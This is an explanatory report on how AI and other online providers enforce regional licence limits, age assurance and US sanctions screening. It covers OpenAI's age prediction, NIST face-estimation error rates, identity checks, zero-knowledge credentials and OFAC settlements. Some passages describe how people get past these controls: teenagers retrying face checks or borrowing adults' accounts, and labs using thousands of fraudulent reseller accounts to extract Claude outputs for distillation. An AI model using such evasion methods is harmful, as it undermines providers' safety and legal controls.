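Geoblocking works only while users have to send requests to the provider's servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer. The developer can check the internet address of each person who downloads the file, as MIT did with PGP, but it cannot check anyone who gets a copy from them. After that, the developer can exclude a region only through a licence term.

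Location limits in model licences can depend on where the user is based or where the model is used. Meta's terms for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could read images, released in 2024, withheld the licence from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. People who used someone else's product built on the models were exempt. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan video model instead prohibited use in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A French citizen who lives in New York could use Meta's model on her laptop while visiting Lyon, because her home is outside the European Union, but running Tencent's model there would breach its licence.

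Neither company would be likely to find out. A regional licence term is as easy to ignore as a box that users tick to declare their location, and it probably deters mainly companies with lawyers. It can still change who is responsible. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's legal duties.

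## Estimating age and checking identity documents

An IP address gives a provider some evidence of a user's location, but not of their age or citizenship. For those, the provider has to look at the user's behavior, face or documents.

Suppose a chatbot company needs to know whether Maya, who is 19, is an adult. It could estimate her age from her face or from how she uses her account, check her passport, or accept a credential from her phone. The credential is a digital statement, signed by someone who has already checked her age, that proves she is over 18 and discloses nothing else.

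Either estimate can be wrong even if Maya is honest. Her passport gives her exact birth date, but it also shows the company her name, nationality and passport number. A credential avoids disclosing those extra details, but it is only as reliable as the check used to issue it.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026. The system uses the behavioural signals described earlier, such as the hours when an account is active and the topics its user discusses. It can override the birth date on the account, so a 15-year-old who entered his father's birth date may still get the version for teenagers. When the system has too little information or confidence, OpenAI defaults to that version, which covers more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

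Suppose the system flags Maya, who mostly asks about coursework. Her account stays open, and she gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. She can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage restrictions or prove that she is an adult through Persona, which also runs Anthropic's checks. According to OpenAI, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that she is 18 or older, ChatGPT lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

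OpenAI calls the selfie check verification, but a selfie without an identity document only produces another estimate. The estimates from behavior and from the selfie could both easily place Maya, who is 19, under 18, because 19-year-olds behave and look much like 17-year-olds. An ID would prove her age, if she has one.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of the chatbot for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the company estimates that they are under 18. Appeals have become more complicated since January, when OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". Its help page now warns that verification is not available to every account. Adults moved into the teenage version by a new age prediction can verify their age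 at any time, but others have to check whether they have the option. Because of a temporary fault, the mobile apps may show the option even to people who can't use it.

### How often the system is wrong

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. Keegan gives the same percentage in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. At that rate, the system would class about 12 million of them as adults.

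The 12 million figure may be too high, because ChatGPT restricts any user who admits to being under 18, whatever the system predicts. If half of the 100 million gave their true age and the system missed 12% of the rest, 6 million would go unrestricted. Neither account states whether the 12% covers all minors or only those who had not already disclosed their age. Nor does either break the figure down by age, although a system that mostly misses 17-year-olds is much better than one that misses 13-year-olds just as often.

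Even so, 12% looks too high for New York. A method that only just met the state's limits would wrongly pass 5.6% of minors if there were equal numbers at each age from 13 to 17, and still only 11.5% if half were 16 and half were 17.

OpenAI has not published how many adults the system restricts by mistake, and the 12% does not measure this. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who got stuck in the teenage version and objected to giving up more personal data to get out, but it gives no rate. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* noted that the company had not disclosed how accurate the system was in testing.

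If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users a week, each percentage point of false alarms would restrict 8 million of them, and a rate of 2% would affect more people than the 12 million missed minors. OpenAI could also reduce the 12% miss rate by flagging more accounts. Without the false alarm rate for adults, an outsider can't tell whether a lower miss rate means the system has improved.

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what the adult version allows. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The company's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously objected in January 2026, partly because its members expected minors to gain access. OpenAI postponed this "adult mode" indefinitely in early March. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that it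 still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. For now, a 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gets the ordinary version of ChatGPT, which is a much smaller problem than the one the board feared.

### Estimating age from a face

Far better figures exist for estimating age from faces, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software on photographs of people of known age. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme and its results. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms. The error rates below come from photographs taken by officials in immigration offices.

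On those photographs, the best algorithm's estimates for people aged 18 to 24 were off by 2.2 years on average. A system that passed everyone who looked 18 would therefore let in many 17-year-olds. The usual remedy is to pass only people who appear to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for further proof. Shops that sell alcohol call this buffer "Challenge 25".

| Share of people whom the software estimated to be 25 or over | Idemia | Yoti | Viante |
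|---|---|---|---|
| Age 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Age 16 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 26.0% |
| Age 17 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 37.3% |
| Age 18 | 3.0% | 8.7% | 45.2% |
| Age 19 | 5.7% | 15.9% | 57.9% |
| **Adults aged 18 to 71 who would need further proof** | 14.0% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

These are one algorithm each from three developers. Across all 33, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% to 52%.

Idemia's algorithm keeps out nearly all minors but fails 97% of 18-year-olds. Maya would have about a 6% chance of passing. The 14% in the last row understates the burden on a chatbot's users, because NIST gave every year of age from 18 to 71 equal weight and a chatbot's users are probably younger on average than that weighting assumes.

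Of the 33 algorithms, 14 stayed within New York's limits at every age from 14 to 17 when the threshold was 25, and 28 did when it was 28. Raising the threshold also increased the share of adults whom Idemia's algorithm would stop, from 14% to 19%. A provider with mediocre software can therefore meet these limits by stopping more adults, but New York also requires methods to resist circumvention, which NIST did not test.

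The errors also vary with sex and place of birth. Yoti's algorithm passed about 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia but only 2% of the boys. Most of the algorithms mistook girls for adults more often than they did boys. Among adults, errors can be more common for men. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers results from May 2026, reports that a new algorithm from Entrust wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. In the same update, the lowest rate at which minors passed Challenge 25 was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. That is not clearly better than Idemia's 1.9%, and the two figures may cover different ages.

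The software can overestimate the same person's age for years. When Hanaoka and colleagues ran it on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina had taken of himself daily since 2000, almost every estimate was too high, often by about five years. A 17-year-old whose age is overestimated this consistently could pass repeatedly. Estimates can also change within seconds. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, they moved as he talked, smiled and frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A teenager who fails once might try again wearing a similar pair.

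NIST's subjects were not trying to look older. An official usually took the picture, and nobody tried to fool the camera with a mask or a video. A teenager at home controls the camera, so miss rates in actual use are probably higher. The August 2025 test included no algorithm under Persona's name, and OpenAI does not publish the threshold that Persona applies to selfies.

### What each document establishes

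A document can give an exact birth date where a face gives only an estimate, but documents differ in what else they prove.

| Evidence | Age | Nationality | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | Exact birth date | Citizenship of the issuing country, though the holder may have another | None |
| US driving licence | Exact birth date | Usually none, since foreigners can get one | An address, possibly an old one |
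| US permanent resident card (green card) | Exact birth date | Not citizenship, but it shows that US export rules do not treat the holder as a foreign person | The right to live in the United States, but no current address |
| Selfie alone | An estimate | None | None |

None of these shows where the user is now or what she does for a living. A document alone doesn't show who is presenting it either, but the live selfie should stop a boy who borrows his father's passport.

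The differences matter most for nationality. The Canadian engineer in Seattle can get a Washington State driving licence much like his American neighbour's. A provider that accepted licences as proof under the June 2026 order would have let him in. The French permanent resident would have needed to show her green card, not her passport. A US passport would have been enough for any American who had one. Many don't, and a birth certificate has no photograph to compare with a selfie. (A few states on the Canadian border, including Washington, also issue an "enhanced" licence that only US citizens can get.)

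### Identity checks at Anthropic

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Anthropic does not name the capabilities, so users can't easily tell in advance whether they will need to show a document.

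Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It does not accept scans, student cards or temporary paper IDs. The document must be original, undamaged and in date, and the user may also have to take a live selfie. A person verifying on behalf of an organisation shows their own ID and gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number.

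Persona collects and stores the images. Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems, but its staff can view them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is the "data controller", the organisation that decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it. It promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing.

OpenAI's arrangement discloses less to the company. OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age, not the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. Anthropic's page gives no deletion deadline. The two companies probably use the check for different purposes. A company that only needs to know someone's age can discard the name once it has an answer, but one that also wants to prevent abuse has some reason to keep a record of whom it has banned.

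By June 2026 Anthropic could therefore inspect passports, but only for a few uses of its service. Its check also accepts a driving licence in place of a passport, which makes sense for confirming who someone is but would not have answered the question in the government's order.

### How the methods compare

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent comparison of methods. It rates each one on how reliably it separates adults from minors, how much harm it causes and how readily people accept it.

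| Method | Reliability | Side effects | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, or a bank or agency that already knows the user's age | High | High | High |
| Estimate from a face | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Estimate from behaviour | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Parental controls | High, if a parent turns them on | Low | Medium |

Lueks and colleagues rate identity documents as reliable because a government backs them, but rate the side effects as high because the checker learns far more than an age and some people have no documents. Estimating age from behaviour requires nothing from the user and can run continuously, which might reveal that a child has taken over an adult's account. But it needs plenty of data, so it works poorly on new accounts and gives companies an excuse to collect more. Lueks and colleagues rate the method's reliability as "low" because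 no clear data on it exists.

Their rating for estimating age from faces seems a little harsh. It relies on NIST's finding that estimates for teenagers were off by three to five years on average. NIST warns that this average is the wrong measure for an age check, which has to avoid large overestimates. With a buffer above the legal age, good software lets through few minors despite a sizeable average error. But it also turns away most 18-year-olds, which a rating of reliability alone does not capture.

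The acceptance column also needs careful interpretation. In one British poll the paper cites, large majorities supported age checks in principle, but only 37% would show proof of age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app. In an Australian survey, about two thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official ID to prove their age, 38% with sharing a face scan or voice print, and only 16% with a company tracking their activity. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the same research as finding that people prefer a face scan to handing over an ID, so the order of the top two is uncertain.) OpenAI's first check is therefore the kind that people like least, though it is also the only one that takes none of their time.

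Lueks and colleagues recommend parental controls first, then age checks that run on the user's own device, and then credentials that hide the user's identity. They reason that a teenager can get around nearly any method with a VPN or an adult's help, so society may as well choose the least harmful ones. This argument is persuasive for a website that checks ages only where the law requires it, but weaker for a service that estimates ages everywhere, because a 15-year-old can't use a VPN to avoid a rule that applies in every country.

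The first choice of Lueks and colleagues, parental controls on the child's device, also gives the provider nothing to rely on, because a chatbot company has no evidence that a parent has set them up. They accept that the provider needs at least a credential where criminal law forbids supplying something to minors.

### The privacy objection

Critics argue that age checks create stores of sensitive documents that criminals will eventually steal. Discord, a chat platform, said in October 2025 that intruders had broken into a company handling its customer support. The intruders may have obtained photographs of government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users, which Discord had collected to review appeals about age. Lueks and colleagues cite a report of a much larger leak of about a billion records, which involved identity data.

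The Discord case shows that mistaking adults for children does more than inconvenience them. Adults send in a passport only when the first check wrongly classifies them as children, so each such mistake can add to the number of identity documents collected.

Deleting documents quickly limits how many a company holds at once. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly restricts 8 million adults in a year and half of them send Persona an ID. If Persona kept the images, it would hold 4 million by the end of the year. If it deleted each one after seven days and the appeals arrived evenly, it would hold about 77,000 at any moment, roughly as many as Discord's vendor exposed. Users have to trust that Persona deletes the images, because they can't check.

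Adults who don't want OpenAI to predict their age from their behaviour can verify it with Persona instead, if their account offers the option. They must then show Persona their face or an identity document. Either way, to use the full service they must disclose something that has little to do with what they are asking about, such as panic attacks or tax.

A breach can also weaken other companies' checks, because someone could use a stolen photograph of a licence to pass as its holder elsewhere. Anthropic requires a physical document, which should stop the crudest attempts but also rules out digital IDs such as mobile driving licences, which are best suited to revealing an age and nothing else.

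### Proving an age and nothing else

A well-designed credential lets Maya prove that she is an adult without anyone sending the chatbot company a document. Her bank, which already knows her birth date, puts it in a digital file and signs the file. A digital signature is a number that only the bank can produce but anyone can check. The file stays on her phone. When the company asks for proof of age, the phone proves that it holds a file with a valid signature and that the birth date in it is more than 18 years ago. The phone sends neither the date nor the signature.

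Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s, using a method called a zero-knowledge proof. In a toy version, Maya wants to show that she knows a secret number, 7, without revealing it. Everyone knows that 2 raised to the power of her number leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

1. Maya picks a random number, say 5, and keeps it to herself. She sends the remainder of 2⁵, which is 9.
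2. The chatbot company sends back a random challenge, say 3.
3. Maya multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number, which makes 26. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here, so she can take away 22 and send 4.
4. The company finds that 2⁴ has a remainder of 16. It then works out 9 × 13³, which also has a remainder of 16, and accepts the proof.

Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare for only one challenge, and the company might choose another. The company can't work out the 7 from the 4 because it doesn't know the random number Maya added. With numbers this small, it could try every possibility, so real systems use enormous ones. An age credential applies the same idea to a longer statement about a signed birth date.

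Even if her birth date is hidden, companies might still recognise her credential. Lueks and colleagues therefore list two further requirements. The bank must not be able to find out where she uses the credential, or it could learn that she visits a gambling site. The sites must not be able to tell that two proofs came from the same person, or they could track her from one site to another.

Some simpler designs protect privacy less well. A bank could issue Maya a stack of single-use vouchers, each with a serial number and the words "over 18". Two sites that see different vouchers can't tell that both are hers. But the bank knows which serial numbers it gave her, so it can identify her if a site passes a voucher back. Lueks and colleagues report that a small age-checking wallet on trial in five European Union countries does not guarantee protection against this, although the Union's planned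 digital identity wallet is supposed to. In 2025 Google proposed skipping the bank and building proofs directly from the data in modern passports and identity cards, but this relies on very recent and complicated cryptography that other experts have yet to check.

A credential could carry facts other than age. If the US government issued one certifying that the holder was a citizen, permanent resident or protected individual, a provider could obey an order like the June one without collecting passports. Lueks and colleagues warn that a system people accept for keeping children off pornography sites could later be used to exclude people by nationality or immigration status. They are right that the technology would not prevent this. But where the law already requires an exclusion, a credential would let entitled users prove their status with much less loss of privacy.

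### Age signals from devices

A phone or computer can also check its owner's age once and share the result with each app. The phone might read the chip in the owner's identity card or estimate their age from a photograph. The card data and photograph stay on the phone, so the check creates no new store of documents elsewhere, and the chatbot company receives only "18 or over". This is much easier to build than a zero-knowledge proof, but the company has to trust the device's result.

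California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) takes the least demanding version of this approach, basing its age brackets on a birth date that nobody has checked. This answers the privacy objection well, but many services then rely on the same self-attestation, so a child who lies once, or whose parent lies for them, doesn't need to lie again.

Lueks and colleagues favour device checks but worry that they would give Apple and Google still more power over what people can do online. They also worry that a rule covering every operating system would apply to free ones such as Linux, which volunteers maintain and anyone can modify. A teenager with some skill could change the signal, and legislators might then be tempted to restrict the software.

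### Lending, theft and missing documents

Even perfect cryptography can't stop an adult from helping a child get past an age check. A woman could verify an account and give her 15-year-old brother the password, or unlock her phone and hand it to him. More frequent checks would help because she would have to be there for each one, but few adults would put up with a chatbot that required a selfie every day.

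Stronger privacy protection makes large-scale credential lending harder to detect. If 400 teenagers use one adult's credential and the service can't link the proofs, they appear to come from 400 different adults. Tying the credential to a chip in one phone prevents copying, and an issuer could limit how many proofs each credential makes in a day. Both measures hinder someone who sells access, but neither stops Maya from helping her brother.

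Theft raises a similar difficulty. If someone steals Maya's phone and can unlock it, her bank needs to cancel the credential. Each site must then be able to check that the credential is no longer valid without identifying which credential it is. This is possible but complicates the system.

Lueks and colleagues think that only continuous age estimation based on behaviour might detect that someone else has started using an account. For example, sudden questions about ninth-grade algebra could prompt a new check. OpenAI already has such a system, but stops running it on an account once the owner has verified their age. This spares adults from repeatedly being mistaken for minors and from further profiling, but it also means that a child can use a verified adult's account for years without the system estimating the child's age.

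People without documents may have no good way to prove their age. Lueks and colleagues cite an estimate that 11% of American adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo ID. Homeless people, migrants and visitors from abroad are also less likely to have the document that a particular system requires. A bank can confirm someone's age, but only if they have an account there and the bank offers the service.

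The usual alternative to an identity document is a face scan, which works well for a 50-year-old whose licence has expired but poorly for Maya. If she has no licence or passport, she has to rely on software that turns away more than 80% of 19-year-olds in the stricter versions NIST tested.

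## Sanctions lists and company ownership

A passport establishes a customer's name, but a provider that has to obey sanctions must also find out whether that name is on a government list and, if the customer is a company, whether people on the list own it.

Suppose three people try to buy subscriptions to an American coding assistant. One is a businessman on the Treasury's sanctions list, on holiday in Lisbon. Another is a web designer in Simferopol, in Crimea, who is on no list. The third works at Iran's embassy in Tokyo and is buying for the embassy. The provider may not sell to any of them without a licence, but a geoblock would stop only the web designer. The provider could sell to her freely if she moved to Kyiv, but it would still need a licence to sell to the businessman, wherever he went, or to any company he owned.

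### Comparing names

Name screening compares customers' names with a sanctions list. The software first standardizes the names, for example by removing accents and converting other alphabets into Latin letters. It then scores how closely each customer's name resembles each name and alias on the list. Possible matches that score above a threshold go to a human reviewer, who compares details such as birth dates and addresses.

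The software has to allow for near matches because one name can have several spellings. The Russian name Юлия may appear as Yulia, Julia or Iuliia. A simple score is the number of letters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one word into another. "Krimea" is one change away from "Crimea", so a tolerance of one would catch it. But a tolerance that works for long names produces too many false alarms for short ones. "Lee", for example, is one change away from "Leo", "Lea" and "See".

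Amazon's screening software missed even easy cases. OFAC (2020) found that it did not flag orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea. It also missed several hundred correctly spelled names and addresses of people on the sanctions list, and orders bound for Iranian embassies.

A better screen would still produce many false alarms. If a provider has a million customers, ten of them on the list, and its software flags one name in 200, it will flag about 5,000 customers, nearly all of them wrongly. Accurate birth dates would rule out most of these matches. If birth dates are spread over 60 years, a wrongly flagged customer has about a one in 22,000 chance of sharing the listed person's date of birth, so on average fewer than one of the 5,000 would.

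Chatbot companies often lack the information needed to check users against sanctions lists. A free account may have only an email address, a birth date that the user typed and a made-up display name that matches nothing on any list. A sanctioned person can open an account without giving his real name.

### The 50% rule

Sanctions also cover some companies that aren't on any list. If listed persons together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the company also counts as "blocked", and Americans generally may not deal with it.

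Suppose Anna and Boris are both on the list. Anna owns 30% of Harbour, a holding company in Cyprus, and Boris owns 25%. Harbour owns most of Quay, a software firm in Dubai, and Quay has a stake in a start-up in Berlin.

| Company | Owners | Share held by blocked owners | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Cyprus | Anna 30%, Boris 25%, others 45% | 55% | Yes |
| Quay, Dubai | Harbour 60%, others 40% | 60% | Yes |
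| Start-up, Berlin | Quay 40%, others 60% | 40% | No |

Neither Anna nor Boris owns half of Harbour, but together they own 55%, so Harbour is blocked. Quay is blocked too, because Harbour's entire 60% stake in it counts. It would be a mistake to multiply 55% by 60% and clear Quay on the grounds that Anna and Boris own only 33% of it. The Berlin start-up is not blocked, because its blocked owners hold only 40%. If Anna bought another 10%, the blocked share would reach 50% and the provider would have to cut the start-up off.

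Under this rule, a small sale can change which companies are blocked. If Boris sold six percentage points of his 25% stake in Harbour to an unconnected buyer, the blocked share of Harbour would fall to 49%. Harbour would no longer count as blocked, so Quay's blocked share would drop from 60% to zero.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns about listed owners who give up property on paper but keep their interest in it. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the warning signs, which include a sale on unreasonable terms, a transfer to a relative, a transfer close to the date of listing, and a former owner who stays involved. If Boris had given his six points to his wife the week before he was listed and still attended board meetings, a provider could not safely rely on the 49%.

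Davis Polk objects that the guidance replaces a clear test with a judgement about all the circumstances, and that OFAC gives no examples of how to clear a suspicious transfer. It also cites recent cases in which OFAC penalised people who had relied on legal advice based on its own published rule. The guidance makes sense as a way to catch Boris. A provider can, at least in principle, look up an ownership percentage in a commercial database, but it has no comparable way to find out who still attends board meetings.

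### Location data that companies did not use

OFAC's settlements with technology firms give some idea of what it expects from a company that knows little about its users. In several of them, the company already had the information it needed to comply.

BitPay lets merchants accept digital currency. According to OFAC (2021), BitPay screened the merchants but not their buyers, even though it sometimes had a buyer's name, address and phone number and, from November 2017, the buyer's IP address. Over about five years it processed 2,102 payments from buyers who appeared to be in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. An AI provider is in a similar position when a developer gives customers access to the provider's model through an API and passes on some information about them.

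ShapeShift, which ran a digital currency exchange from Denver, had no sanctions programme until OFAC sent it a subpoena. The company conceded that IP addresses were its "only available indicator" of a user's location, but it had not screened them. OFAC (2025) counted 17,183 transactions with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria.

TradeStation, an online broker, had a geoblock, but it stopped working. OFAC (2026) describes how an employee turned off a firewall to install an update and forgot to turn it back on. A second check was meant to catch users of the mobile app, but it read the IP address of the company's server in the United States instead of the user's. TradeStation also let its subscription to daily alerts about blocked logins lapse, and for eight months its compliance staff did nothing about the missing alerts.

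| Company | Value of transactions | Settlement | Settlement as a share of value | Reported itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $269,000 | $134,523 | 50% | Yes |
| BitPay | $129,000 | $507,375 | 395% | No |
| ShapeShift | $12.6 million | $750,000 | 6% | No |
| TradeStation | $4.4 million | $1.1 million | 25% | Yes |

ShapeShift's figure is misleadingly low. OFAC started its calculation at $39.5 million and settled for far less, partly because the company had closed and had little money. All four amounts were a tiny fraction of the legal maximum, which exceeded $1 billion for Amazon.

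In the BitPay case, OFAC stressed the importance of "screening all available information". For a chatbot company, that might include users' messages. If a user with a Polish IP address writes "I'm at home in Sevastopol and the power is out", the company arguably has information that he is in Crimea. None of the four settlements depended on the text of private messages, and requiring companies to search messages for signs of location would seriously intrude on users' privacy. But a company that already analyses conversations for other purposes would find it harder to explain why it ignored such a message.

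### Anthropic's ownership ban

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced its own ownership test. Its terms already prohibited the use of its services in certain regions, including China. The new rule also bars organisations controlled from those regions through ownership, regardless of where they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions.

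Anthropic's wording resembles OFAC's rule, but the owner does not have to be on a list; having its headquarters in a restricted country is enough. The threshold is "more than 50%", so a joint venture split equally between a Chinese company and a French one falls outside it, though the broader language about control might still cover it. Anthropic did not explain how to count indirect ownership. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that owns 60% of an app maker in Jakarta, OFAC's method counts the Chinese company's stake in the app maker as 60%, enough to bar it. Multiplying the two stakes gives 36%, which is too low to bar the app maker.

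Anthropic's refusal to serve any business with a Chinese parent is company policy, and no law required a ban that broad. If a barred subsidiary gets an account, it has broken its contract with Anthropic, but Anthropic owes no penalty unless a separate legal restriction also applies. Liability under sanctions is strict, so a provider that serves a sanctioned company breaks the law even if it didn't know who the customer was. Anthropic can also make exceptions to its own rule, while a sale that sanctions forbid needs a government license.

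Anthropic gave several reasons. Companies controlled by authoritarian states may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and they would find this hard to resist wherever their offices are. They could use Claude to build products that end up serving a hostile military, or to improve their own AI models and compete with American and allied firms.

The argument about state pressure is a good reason to consider ownership as well as location, since a parent company in Shanghai can give orders to a subsidiary in Singapore. But restricting access by ownership also excludes companies that pose little obvious danger. A Swedish carmaker with Swedish managers and an 80% Chinese shareholder would lose access, even though sanctions law allows the provider to serve it. The argument about competition suits Anthropic commercially, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want evidence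 that the copying happens.

### Finding the owner of a small or indirect customer

Suppose a developer at the Jakarta app maker opens an account with her personal email address and bank card, then uses it to write code for her employer. The provider sees an Indonesian customer in Indonesia. It might notice the employer's name in the code, but it could not tell from the name that the company has a shareholder in Shanghai.

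The provider could ask for the employer's registration number and look up its owners, but public registers are of limited help. Britain requires most companies to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares. If Harbour were British, the register would list Anna's 30% stake but not Boris's stake of exactly 25%, so a provider that added up the listed stakes would clear a blocked company. Elsewhere, the provider may find no public ownership records. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' ultimate owners, and in 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting theirs.

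Even an hour of a reviewer's time costs more than a $20 subscription, so a provider will probably research its large customers and ask the small ones to promise that they are eligible. That may be a reasonable way to enforce a company's own policy, but it leaves the provider exposed to liability for sanctions violations, even though OFAC expects companies to match their controls to the risk.

Resellers make sanctions screening harder, because the provider may never learn the customer's name. In Russia, Microsoft sold software through partner companies that billed customers directly. OFAC (2023) found that Microsoft often lacked complete or accurate information about who the final customers were. Its screening also missed companies owned by listed persons, and names in Cyrillic or Chinese script. After Microsoft turned away a subsidiary of a listed Russian company, employees in Russia arranged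 the orders under a pseudonym.

Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million over 1,339 apparent violations, most of them involving blocked Russian parties or people in Crimea. OFAC advised companies that sell through intermediaries to have enough "visibility into end users", particularly where they keep providing a service after the sale. An AI model sold through a cloud platform fits that description, since it answers new requests every day. The cloud company usually has the customer's name and payment details. The model developer can require the cloud company by contract to screen customers and can audit the results, but it still depends on the cloud company's checks.

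### False accounts and resellers

The ban on subsidiaries did not end access from China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The labs allegedly used the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000. The labs reached Claude through commercial services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

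Later reports gave larger figures. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic named seven labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign.

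These numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused labs and campaigns for tighter export controls. They include only what Anthropic detected, so the rise from 16 million to 151 million may partly reflect better detection. But even the February figure is far too large to be explained by a few employees ignoring the terms of service. It supports Anthropic's worry about copying, and it shows that an ownership rule does little to stop people who lie about who they are.

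The February exchanges averaged roughly 700 per account across 24,000 accounts, a number an ordinary programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it noticed the activity when it looked at many accounts together and found the same narrow kinds of request at enormous volume. It now shares warning signs with other labs and cloud companies, and has tightened verification for some types of account.

That kind of detection finds copying, which is only part of what the ban forbids. A barred subsidiary that uses Claude to answer customers' emails looks like any other business doing the same. Anthropic would probably have to find out who owns it some other way.

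### Slack and GitHub

On December 19, 2018, the workplace messaging service Slack updated the system it used to comply with US sanctions and mistakenly closed some accounts. SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018) reported closures in Finland and Canada. One user said she had lost her account for legally visiting Cuba many years earlier. A PhD student in Canada attributed the closure of his account to his ethnicity.

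Slack's *An apology and an update* (2018) said the company did not use nationality or ethnicity and had no information about either. Its system relied mainly on IP addresses. This account is probably true, and it is consistent with what the student saw. The people most likely to have logged in from Tehran are people with family there, so a rule that closes every account with an old Iranian IP address will affect many Iranians living abroad, even if nobody intended it to.

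Slack's mistake was to treat a past location as a permanent fact about the user. An engineer who lives in Vancouver and spends a week with her parents in Iran is restricted only during that week. Slack restored most of the accounts within two days and announced that it would soon block by current location instead, so that travellers would lose access only during their trip. It declined to tell the Associated Press (2018) how many people it had cut off.

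GitHub acted more deliberately in July 2019, when it cut off users in Iran, Syria and Crimea from paid accounts and from private repositories, where programmers keep unpublished code. According to GeekWire (2019), public repositories stayed open, and GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had done no more than the law required. Investigating and Archiving Git's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* says that users discovered the restrictions when they could no longer reach their private code.

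GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access* reported that GitHub had also restricted some users by mistake and was working through their appeals. Travellers also had to appeal after they came home. This was harder on them than Slack's revised policy, which restored access automatically.

GitHub's restrictions on users in Iran ended in January 2021, when it announced in *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) that it had a US government licence to offer all its free and paid services there. GitHub now says it judges location from several sources, including IP addresses and payment history, and does not use nationality or ethnicity. It still offers only limited free services in Crimea. It does not let some restricted users download or delete their private code, because it believes the law forbids this.

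Comparable figures for AI companies are hard to find. Anthropic's published totals of reversed bans do not separate out mistakes about location, ownership or age.

### Harm to people whom sanctions do not target

Critics say that cautious companies hurt people whom sanctions were never meant to reach. During Slack's 2018 account closures, the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, wrote to the company that enforcing sanctions too broadly causes substantial harm and can look like discrimination. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021), people in Iran without foreign services have to rely largely on domestic ones that the state can monitor. This is especially dangerous for dissidents, who are not the intended targets of American sanctions.

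Companies can reply that OFAC penalises them only for doing too little. TradeStation earned less than $2,000 from its 481 forbidden trades and paid OFAC more than 550 times that amount. If it had wrongly turned away 481 customers in Toronto, it would have owed OFAC nothing. Companies can therefore argue that complaints about their caution should go to the government, which wrote the rules.

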